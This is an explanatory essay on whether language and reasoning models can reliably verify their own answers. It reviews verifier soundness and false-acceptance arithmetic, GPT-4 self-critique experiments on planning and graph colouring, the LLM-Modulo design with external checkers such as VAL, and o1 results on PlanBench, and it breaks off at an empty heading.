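# Whether reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards can reliably check their own work

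## What it means for a model to check its own work

Self-verification is a language model's judgement of whether its own answer is correct. A model can make that judgement while it is still working on a problem, or in a separate pass, when someone gives it the finished answer and asks whether it is correct. A model that could recognize its wrong answers could discard them and try again, with less supervision from people or other software. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups found that language models were bad at checking their own answers to planning problems and puzzles, and some concluded that the checking has to happen outside the model. Models and the way developers train them have changed a good deal since then.

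The generator is the model when it produces a candidate, such as an answer, a plan or a proof. The verifier is whatever judges the candidate correct or incorrect. It can be an ordinary program, a second model, or the same model under a different prompt. A verifier is sound if it never accepts an incorrect candidate.

Graph colouring makes a good small example, and Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, used it to test GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them, and the task is to give each point one of a few colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Take four points A, B, C and D, edges A–B, B–C, C–A and C–D, and three colours. A generator proposes A red, B green, C blue, D blue. The verifier goes down the list of edges.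 A–B is fine, B–C is fine, C–A is fine, and C–D joins blue to blue, so it rejects the colouring. The verifier that Stechly and colleagues wrote is a short program with a single loop that does exactly this. It is sound, because a colouring with a clash in it cannot get past the edge where the clash is. (Soundness alone is a modest property. A program that rejects everything is sound too.)

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before giving its final answer. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a program scores the output, usually by comparing the final answer with a known one. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The problems need not be mathematical. For *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised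 Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) wrote a grader for 1,877 exercises in diagnosing failed training runs.

In RLVR, an outside program checks the model's answers, but only during training. Once the model is in use, nobody has the answer key, and the model has to do any checking itself. The program also tends to check only the final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can therefore be rewarded for a correct answer it reached through flawed logic. So you can't infer how well a model judges solutions from how well it solves problems.

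### Why checking looks easier than solving

In a graph with four points and four edges, there are 81 ways to assign three colours to the points, but checking that connected points have different colours takes only four comparisons. With 50 points there are about 7 × 10²³ ways, but a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing edges) has at most 144 edges to check. Such problems belong to the class NP, which means a program can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an always-fast way to find solutions to the hardest problems in NP, which include graph colouring, and most researchers believe none exists, though this is unproven. The hopeful argument for language models is that, because checking can be easier than finding, a model that solves a problem only occasionally should still recognise a solution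 when it has one.

Stechly and colleagues reply that a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model if the model is doing something closer to approximate retrieval, in which it recalls something similar from its training text. Complexity classes describe how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. A network asked whether a graph colouring is right produces a likely next word, and it may answer "correct" because that word is likely, without having checked each edge.

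This reply shows that good checking isn't guaranteed, but not that models check badly. It took an experiment to show that GPT-4 did. A reasoning model can, in effect, run the loop by writing out the edges one at a time in its chain of thought. Its reliability then depends on how often it makes a mistake. If it gets each comparison right 99 times in 100, and its mistakes are independent, it will check all 144 edges correctly about 24% of the time.

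There is some direct evidence that a model can fail to check its own answers even when the check is formally easy. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles to base models, which are trained only to predict text. Each model scored its own solutions, and the researchers kept those that scored well. This filter made essentially no difference to accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but it raised the 72-billion-parameter version's accuracy by 17 percentage points, from about 9%. Song and colleagues suspect that most models struggled because their training data included very little checked Sudoku, though it included plenty of checked mathematics. They acknowledge that this explanation is post hoc.

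The complexity argument also has a version about learning, which the reply weakens less. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) conjecture that when verifiers are simpler than generators, learning the verifier takes less data, even if both are networks of the same kind. They offer this to explain why training against a learned judge often beats training directly on examples, and they claim only that they found less evidence against it than against rival explanations. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) adds a proof and an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Pythia-1B, a small open model, learned to recognise valid cycles without learning to produce them. The two skills are therefore separable within one network, but this only partly helps the hopeful side,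 since it also means that a network can learn to produce answers without learning to judge them.

### Sudoku, matrix products and recalled facts

Even for algorithms, only some tasks have answers that are easy to check. To check a completed nine-by-nine Sudoku, you confirm that every row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9, without needing to know how it was solved. The natural way to check the product of two four-by-four matrices is to recompute all sixteen entries. Freivalds' test instead multiplies both sides of the equation by a random vector and compares the results. This takes much less computation than recomputing the product when the matrices are large, but it sometimes misses an error, and it saves little on four-by-four matrices. Strictly speaking, the test is an exception to the claim in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) that verifying a matrix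 product offers no shortcut. That study compared 37 models on nine sets of tasks, including Sudoku and matrix multiplication.

Checking a recalled fact involves hardly any computation. Confirming from memory that Canberra is the capital of Australia requires the same memory as answering the question. As this would predict, Song and colleagues found that filtering answers to 3,610 trivia questions by the model's own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point for Qwen-2 models of every size.

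In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tested them after every pass through the training text. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to recognise it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was also better at recognising the final scores of real basketball games from around 2013 than at producing them. It gave the right score half the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change accuracy on either task, which makes sense if there is no procedure for a chain of thought to write out. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the open models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but also kept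 accepting the old one.

### How many accepted answers are correct

A verifier's false acceptance rate, which papers call the false positive rate (FPR), is the share of incorrect candidates that it accepts. Its false rejection rate, which papers call the false negative rate, is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, or one minus the false rejection rate.

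Someone who uses the verifier mostly wants to know something else: of the answers that got through, how many are correct? Let p be the generator's accuracy. A fraction p of all answers are correct, and the verifier accepts a share TPR of those, which makes p·TPR. The remaining 1 − p are incorrect, and it accepts a share FPR of those, which makes (1 − p)·FPR. Divide the correct acceptances by all acceptances:

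share of accepted answers that are correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Lu and colleagues subtract p from this and call the difference the verifier gain. The following example uses 1,000 answers, with p = 0.4 and TPR = 0.9.

| False acceptance rate | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Share correct among accepted | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sound) | 360 | 0 | 100% | 60 points |
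| 0.2 | 360 | 120 | 75% | 35 points |
| 0.5 | 360 | 300 | 55% | 15 points |
| 0.8 | 360 | 480 | 43% | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 360 | 540 | 40% | 0 |

The verifier in the bottom row is worthless because it accepts 90% of wrong answers as well as 90% of correct ones. The ratio of TPR to FPR matters because the odds that an answer is correct are multiplied by that ratio when the verifier accepts it. The accuracy of the verdicts can hide this problem. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves every answer has 90% accurate verdicts but a gain of zero.

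More computing power can make up for a verifier's false rejections, but not for its false acceptances, because a wrong answer that passes ends the search. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 30% of correct answers and 2% of incorrect ones. With p = 0.4, 91% of the answers it accepts are correct, but the generator needs seven or eight tries on average to get one accepted. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the general point that, with an imperfect verifier, resampling until an answer passes has a ceiling on its accuracy that no amount of computing removes.

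The formula pools all the problems together, so it can overstate the gain from resampling. If the generator gets every problem right on 40% of its tries, resampling until the verifier accepts an answer gives 75% correct at a false acceptance rate of 0.2. But a generator that always solves 400 problems out of 1,000 and never solves the other 600 also has p = 0.4. Resampling then produces wrong answers to the 600 until the verifier accepts one for each, and the final score is still 40%, unless the system is allowed to leave problems unanswered. Real models fall between these two cases. Lu and colleagues tested actual resampling with 144 pairings of generator and verifier, and the calculated gain tracked the actual gain, more closely with ten attempts per problem than with three.

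The false acceptance rate also depends on which wrong answers the verifier is given. With GPT-5.4's basketball figures (p = 0.5, TPR = 0.8, FPR = 0.12), the formula implies that 87% of accepted scores would be correct. But the experimenters supplied the wrong scores in that test, which were altered versions of the right ones. In self-verification, the wrong answers are ones the model itself produced as plausible, and it may well accept far more of those. This probably explains part of the difference between the trivia result of Song and colleagues and the findings of Davidson and colleagues, though the models also differ.

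### Three quantities that share a name

Papers on this subject constantly refer to a "generator-verifier gap" or "generation-verification gap", and they do not all mean the same thing.

Song and colleagues define the gap as the improvement in accuracy from favouring the answers that the verifier scores well, so a large gap is good. When the verifier simply accepts or rejects answers, this is closely related to verifier gain. They also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, since a generator at 99% accuracy can gain only one point. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses "gap" in much the same way, with a majority vote over several samples as the verifier.

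*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "gap" in nearly the opposite sense. It takes the share of problems where at least one of several samples is correct and subtracts the share where the verifier picks a correct sample. A large difference, called the selection gap, is bad because the model produced correct answers that the system failed to pick.

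Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems with a single try, and produces at least one correct answer for 80 of them when given ten tries. A verifier that picks a correct answer for 55 gives an improvement of 15 points and leaves a selection gap of 25. A better verifier that picks correctly for 70 gives an improvement of 30 and leaves a selection gap of 10. The two always add up to 40 points, so better picking raises the improvement and shrinks the selection gap by the same amount. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "gap" to mean the selection gap, so they can present shrinking it as an achievement. Song and colleagues use the word for the improvement, so when their gap falls to nearly zero after two or three rounds of self-training, it means the model has stopped getting better.

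The remaining sense is a verifier's lead in skill over its generator. Shao and colleagues use it when they write about maintaining the gap as the generator becomes stronger, since a verifier that falls behind can no longer help the generator improve. The idea is older than reasoning models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well OpenAI's models could produce answers, tell good answers from bad, and describe the flaws. They saw no clear trend of the models' ability to describe flaws catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad, and inferred that even large models may have knowledge of flaws that they do not articulate.

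Comparing a model's skill at verifying with its skill at generating is awkward, because a verifier that guesses at random is right half the time on a balanced set, while a generator that guesses is almost never right. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) puts both skills on one scale by comparing the model's uncertainty about its ordinary responses with its uncertainty about the ones it picks as best, but uncertainty is not the same as error.

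### What "reliably" could mean

A weak standard is that self-verification should beat having no check, which only requires TPR to exceed FPR. The verifier in the table with a false acceptance rate of 0.8 meets this standard, with a 3-point gain. Whether that gain justifies a second pass depends on how much compute it takes.

A more demanding standard is that the model should be good enough to pick among its own samples. The relevant measure is the selection gap, and the fair comparison is with other selection methods that need little compute, such as a majority vote. A verifier can meet this standard despite making many mistakes, as long as it tends to score correct samples above incorrect ones on the same problem.

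The strictest standard is that accepted answers should be safe to use without further review, which we can take to mean that, say, 99% of them are correct. With p = 0.4 and TPR = 0.9, the false acceptance rate must then be about 0.6% or lower, so the 20% rate that looked respectable earlier is more than thirty times too high. With p = 0.9, the rate can be as high as about 8%. A generator that is right 99% of the time meets the standard even if the verifier approves everything, in which case the self-check contributes nothing.

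## How GPT-4 failed to critique its own plans and puzzles

Before reasoning models existed, researchers tried to make language models check their own work through prompting alone. Two papers from March 2023 made the idea popular. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote feedback on its own output and then rewrote the output. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote down lessons from a failed attempt before trying again. Both papers reported large improvements. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University doubted that these improvements would carry over to problems with definite right answers, and tested GPT-4 on several kinds of these problems.

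### Up to fifteen rounds of self-critique

In the loop that Stechly and colleagues built, a program turns a problem into an English prompt, and GPT-4 proposes an answer. The program then uses a separate query to have GPT-4 judge whether the answer is correct and, if not, identify what is wrong. If GPT-4 approves the answer, the loop ends. Otherwise, the program prompts GPT-4 to try again, including all the attempts and critiques so far. If GPT-4 has approved nothing after 15 rounds, its latest answer counts as final.

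The experiment covered 100 problems in each of four domains. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The graph colouring problems used small planar graphs. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible. For example, the hand can't pick up a block with another block on top. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the words replaced, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and a "clear" block becomes a "province" object.

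For comparison, a sound verifier replaced GPT-4 as the checker and sent it the first error in each wrong answer. For plans, the verifier was VAL, an existing program that steps through a plan and checks every precondition and the goal.

| Domain | Single answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, first error reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
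| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |

GPT-4's Blocksworld score rose by 15 points with self-critique, so self-critique did not always do harm. Its score dropped by two problems in Game of 24 and four in Mystery Blocksworld, which could be chance. The drop in graph colouring is too large to be chance, as is the gap between self-critique and the sound verifier in every domain except Mystery Blocksworld, where even the sound verifier helped little.

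In one transcript, an orange block starts on a yellow one, which sits on a red one, and a blue block stands alone. The goal is a single tower with orange at the bottom, then red, blue and yellow. GPT-4's first plan put blue on red and later called for picking up red from underneath. GPT-4 rejected this plan for the wrong reason, writing that yellow could not move because blue was on top of it, when blue was on red. The second plan called for stacking orange on red while blue was still there, and GPT-4 correctly identified that error. GPT-4 then approved the third plan, which broke no rules but built the tower in the wrong order (red, blue, orange, yellow).

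### Rejecting correct colourings

A run like this combines a verdict, a critique and a revision, and each can fail separately. To measure the verdicts alone, Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a prepared mix of correct answers, near misses, random answers and some of its own attempts.

| Domain | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
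| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

GPT-4's main fault in graph colouring was rejecting correct answers, the opposite of the pattern later found in reasoning models. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its verdicts were 72% accurate, but rejecting every colouring would have scored 76%, because most were wrong. Five of the 30 colourings it accepted (17%) were correct, compared with 24% of the whole set, so a colouring it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected nearly every plan.

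GPT-4's verdicts on Blocksworld plans were informative, which fits the improvement there. By the same reasoning, its Game of 24 results should have improved too, but they didn't. This is probably partly because GPT-4 found its own mistakes harder to catch than the ones in the mixture. The researchers had altered or randomly generated most of the wrong expressions in the mixture, and the published counts imply that GPT-4 accepted about 10% of those. It accepted about 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions (35%) and 17 of its own 45 wrong Blocksworld plans (38%).

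An earlier study by the same group, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), ran GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems and got almost the same scores: 40% for a single answer, 55% with self-critique and 88% with VAL. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong plans, which looks worse than the later result. But the study counted only the plans on which the loop ended, and the loop ends when GPT-4 approves a plan, so the wrong plans it accepted were bound to be overrepresented. Of the 92 final plans GPT-4 approved, 54 worked, so a user who trusted its approval would have had a working plan 59% of the time.

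### Invented edges and preconditions

Even when GPT-4 was right that an answer was wrong, it often gave the wrong reason. It flagged 25 of its own 40 inexecutable Blocksworld plans as invalid, but it didn't correctly name the first impossible action and the precondition that failed for any of them. In one Mystery Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 rejected the first step of its own plan, claiming that the starting conditions didn't include "province object b", although the prompt listed that fact. The plan actually failed at the third step.

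According to Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 typically critiqued a graph colouring by picking two points of the same colour and falsely claiming that an edge joined them. It did this in 256 of 500 critiques, including 72 of the 100 in which the researchers had supplied a correct colouring. This helps to explain why GPT-4 rejected correct colourings. Nearly all of them have unconnected points of the same colour, so a checker that invents edges can nearly always find a reason to object.

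A published run on a graph with 14 points and 17 edges shows the damage. GPT-4's second attempt had one clash, between points 3 and 11, and changing the colour of point 3 would have solved the problem. GPT-4's critique missed this clash and reported three others, between points 2 and 3, 7 and 11, and 9 and 13. The graph has no edges between those pairs. The next attempt had two clashes, and GPT-4 never reached a correct colouring.

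GPT-4's later attempts must have been worse than its first ones, because wrongful rejection alone can't explain the fall from 16% to 2%. If the later attempts had been as good, a loop that rejected every colouring would still have ended on a correct one about 16% of the time. The false critiques probably made the later attempts worse. When a sound verifier told GPT-4 only that its colourings were wrong, the prompt also filled up with failed attempts, yet the score reached 38%.

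### What a correct critique was worth

Stechly and colleagues next tested whether critiques would help if they were always true. They varied how much feedback the sound verifier gave GPT-4, from saying only that an answer was wrong to listing every error. Then they removed the feedback and the history. They gave GPT-4 the original prompt repeatedly, and the sound verifier picked out a correct answer if one appeared.

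| Domain | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told all errors | 15 fresh guesses | 25 fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

(An appendix to the study gives 6% rather than 8% for first-error feedback in Mystery Blocksworld.)

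Twenty-five fresh guesses beat nine of the 11 feedback conditions. Fresh guessing had more attempts, since the feedback loops stopped at 15 rounds, but each fresh guess needs only the original prompt, while the loop's prompt grows every round. With 15 attempts each, first-error feedback beat fresh guessing by 10 points in Game of 24 and by 19 in Blocksworld, but was slightly behind in the other two domains. In Game of 24, GPT-4 achieved most of that lead when told only that its answer was wrong, probably because its failed attempts were in the prompt and it avoided repeating them.

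Stechly and colleagues concluded from this that a language model is mainly useful as a source of ideas, and that sound external checkers should judge those ideas, a design they call LLM-Modulo. The table supports this conclusion for three of the domains, where even perfect critiques would have added little to the verdict on whether an answer was correct.

Blocksworld is an exception, which the paper plays down by reporting very little difference between the levels of feedback. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, a gap too wide to be luck. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller gap, 74% against 86% on 50 problems, and also called the effect minimal. One possible reason for the gap is that a failed precondition in Blocksworld nearly determines the repair. If the red block isn't clear, whatever is on top of it has to be moved. Recolouring a point, by contrast, can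 cause a new clash somewhere else. But Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic, and detailed feedback didn't help there, so GPT-4 could apparently use a good critique only when the wording was familiar.

The fresh guesses also show that GPT-4 often produced correct answers that voting did not select. In graph colouring, at least one of 15 guesses was correct for 40% of the problems, but the most common guess was correct for only 14%, a selection gap of 26 points. Voting works poorly on these tasks because one graph can have many correct colourings, which split the vote.

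### Where the optimistic results came from

The *Self-Refine* results look less contradictory when separated by task. GPT-4 gained most in writing conversational replies, where judges' preference for its output rose from 25% to 75%. On school mathematics problems, all three models tested gained between zero and 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the models' inability to tell whether an answer contained an error. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to five points or more. The optimists had therefore already reported that self-checking failed on mathematics, although the model there approved too many answers, whereas GPT-4 approved too few in graph colouring.

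*Reflexion* usually took its success signal from outside the model. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the known one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. For programming, GPT-4 wrote its own tests and a computer ran them, which is a partly external check. This raised accuracy from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another such set. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

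Shinn and colleagues also compared the effects of written reflection and tests, separately and together, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt, 52% with reflection alone, 60% with tests alone, and 68% with both. This is some evidence that a written critique helps once a working check exists, which is consistent with the Blocksworld result, though each eight-point difference is only four problems.

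*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, made the broadest criticism of self-correction. It pointed out that several reported gains came from loops that stopped once the model's answer matched the known correct one, so they could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with and without this help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the known answers determined when to stop. Without them, it fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two.

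Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, which asked for text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. Only the feedback prompt clearly said to use all of them. When they moved that instruction to the opening prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 82% of the concepts on its first try, and self-correction lowered this to 75%.

### One model, small samples and particular prompts

The Arizona State studies tested only GPT-4, so its failures may have been unique to that model. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2, and none improved on any benchmark without outside help. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 36.5%. The failures were therefore not unique to GPT-4, though these results cover only models from 2023.

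Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets, but gave the other models only 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 on HotPotQA. These sample sizes matter more for the small differences than for the main result. With its best prompt, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer of the 200 GSM8K questions right after self-correction, so it is fairer to say that self-correction had no effect there than that it did harm.

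A stronger objection is that the wording of the prompts may have caused the failures. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find problems with their answers, which presumes that there are some. After one round of this, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 76% to 38%. They tried more neutral wordings with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that said the answer might be correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo mostly lost only a few points, but Llama-2 still lost more than 20 on the same test. A leading prompt can therefore make the losses much worse, but the more neutral wordings did not improve scores.

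Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict. In Game of 24, it then accepted only 0.2% of wrong expressions and rejected 4.3% of correct ones. The full loop's score rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% achieved with a sound verifier, though the checks took 17 times as much output text. So GPT-4 had failed on Game of 24 largely because it hadn't written out the arithmetic.

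The same change did not fix the problem in the other domains. GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings, and the loop solved no colouring problems. Its success rate went from 55% to 53% on Blocksworld and from 0% to 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. A four-number expression has only three operations to check, while even the 14-point graph has 17 edges, and GPT-4 had to copy each edge correctly from the prompt before it could compare colours.

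## External checking with the LLM-Modulo loop

The loop in which a sound verifier corrected GPT-4 was a simple version of LLM-Modulo. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed the full design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can't plan or check plans on their own, but have approximate knowledge of almost every subject.

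### From a proposed plan to an accepted one

The language model reads a description of the problem and proposes a plan, which a bank of critics then examines. Hard critics check whether the plan is valid, for example whether every action is possible when its turn comes, or whether a trip stays within budget. VAL is a hard critic, and a simulator can be one too. Soft critics check preferences, such as whether the plan would make sense to the people who have to work with it. A soft critic can itself be a language model, because the plan's correctness doesn't depend on its output.

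Some critics need the plan in a special format, so a language model translates it. A critic can report errors in more or less detail and can suggest a repair. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The controller can also ask for a plan very different from the earlier ones, so the model doesn't keep returning to the same idea. A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic accepts it.

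People help write the model of the task once for each kind of problem, and fill in missing details for each new problem. They do not prompt the language model round after round, because that would take too much of their time and because a person who keeps asking for another try until the answer looks right may be steering the model towards it. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

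For example, suppose a blue block sits on a red one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to have red on yellow. VAL needs a model of this task in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard format for planning problems. One file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the starting position and the goal. The loop might then run like this:

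| Round | Proposed plan | VAL's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up red; stack red on yellow | Step 1 is impossible: red is not clear |
| 2 | Unstack blue from red; pick up red; stack red on yellow | Step 2 is impossible: the hand is not empty |
| 3 | Unstack blue from red; put down blue; pick up red; stack red on yellow | Every step is possible and the goal holds |

The loop ends with the third plan, which counts as a solution because every hard critic has accepted it. A soft critic might mark the plan down because the user would have liked the blue block back on top of the tower, but that would not disqualify it.

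### What acceptance guarantees

An accepted plan reaches the goal using only actions that the task model allows, however bad the language model is. VAL would reject every invalid plan from a generator that typed at random, though such a generator would almost never produce a valid one. The loop is therefore not guaranteed to find a plan, because the language model may never propose a valid one. For the same reason, running out of rounds doesn't show that a problem has no solution.

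The loop also does not guarantee that the task model is right. If the PDDL file left out the rule that a block must be clear before the hand can pick it up, VAL would accept the first plan in the table. Kambhampati and colleagues expect language models to help draft these files and human experts to correct them, so such mistakes are a real possibility. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a similar failure in a different system. A verifier judged all 42 of its test cases correctly, but in use, the language model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems.

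Translation is another weak point. If a language model rewrites the plan for VAL, the guarantee covers the rewritten plan, which may differ from the one the user reads. Soft critics that are language models provide no guarantee.

### Results with models from before o1

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the loop reached 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on Logistics, a set of delivery problems. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan in the unfamiliar wording. Every plan the loop returned was valid according to the task model.

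The other case study used a travel-planning benchmark with constraints such as a budget and a varied choice of attractions. With the best prompting methods, GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored 0.7%. Kambhampati and colleagues turned the constraints into critics and report six times the baseline performance within ten rounds, though that is still only about 4%. The language model also wrote working code for the hard critics and, with light human supervision, listed which critics the task needed.

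Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner, which uses a search algorithm to find a sequence of actions, would have solved the Blocksworld problems with far less computation. Their case for the loop is based on problems that no existing planner can take as input, such as planning a varied holiday within a budget. For such a problem, it is easier to write and combine several small checkers than to write one program that solves it.

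### How o1 did on PlanBench

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first large reasoning models (LRMs). Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) had tested them on PlanBench, a 2022 planning benchmark, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The part of PlanBench that the group retested most often has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, plus the same 600 in the Mystery wording. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best Blocksworld score, 62.6%, and none reached 5% on the Mystery version. Giving GPT-4 a translation back into ordinary words raised its Mystery score only to 10%.

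Because the Mystery wording might have been in o1's training data, the researchers also made a version with random strings for names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then extended the tests to other problems.

| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Blocksworld with random names | 37.3% | 3.5% |
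| Logistics | 94% | not tested |
| Logistics with random names | 52% | not tested |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | 23.6% | 0.9% |

These scores were far above those of earlier models, but they fell sharply when the words were unfamiliar or the plans were long. The prompts with random names also used PDDL instead of English, which may account for some of the drop on those prompts. Most of the larger problems that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

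Valmeekam and colleagues also changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview correctly called 27% of them unsolvable, whereas earlier models had almost never called a problem unsolvable. It gave an empty plan without explanation for 19% and a full but wrong plan for the other 54%. It never called a solvable problem unsolvable. With random names, it called 16% of the unsolvable problems and 11.5% of the solvable ones unsolvable. In an even mix of the two, only 58% of the problems it called unsolvable would actually be unsolvable, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

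o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every one of the standard problems in a fraction of a second each on a personal computer. The price objection soon weakened. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, found that R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 97% of the Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of the Mystery ones for about $2 per 100.

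### What the loop added to o1

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* also tested o1 inside the loop on five sets of hard problems. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes across a grid to their targets, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Travel planning uses the same benchmark as the earlier case study, and trip planning asks for a route between cities using direct flights.

The study did not test o1 with fresh guesses and a verifier to pick out the correct ones, as Stechly and colleagues had done with GPT-4. But its figures allow an upper estimate of how o1 would have done. A model that solves 24% of a set on one try would be expected to solve 85% in seven independent tries if every problem were equally hard, and fewer if some were harder than others. The last column gives this estimate for each set.

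| Problem set | o1-preview alone | In the loop | Rounds | Most to expect from fresh guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | nearly 100% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

In Blocksworld, the loop did better than fresh guesses plausibly could, so the feedback must have helped o1 repair its plans. Naming the first error had also helped GPT-4 most in Blocksworld. Feedback probably helped in travel and trip planning as well. The loop only matched the estimate for fresh guesses there, but that estimate is surely too high because it assumes all problems are equally hard. In Sokoban and graph colouring, repeated guessing with a sound verifier could explain the whole gain. Valmeekam and colleagues say they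 can't know how o1 used the critiques, because OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought.

The loop helped o1-mini less on the hardest planning problems. Its score on the long Blocksworld problems rose from 0.9% to 10%, and in Sokoban it solved seven problems instead of six. The extra rounds also raised the cost of running o1-preview on the 55 Sokoban puzzles from $43 to $203. On an easier task, scheduling meetings, the non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with a loop for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

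### Scores on newer and harder problems

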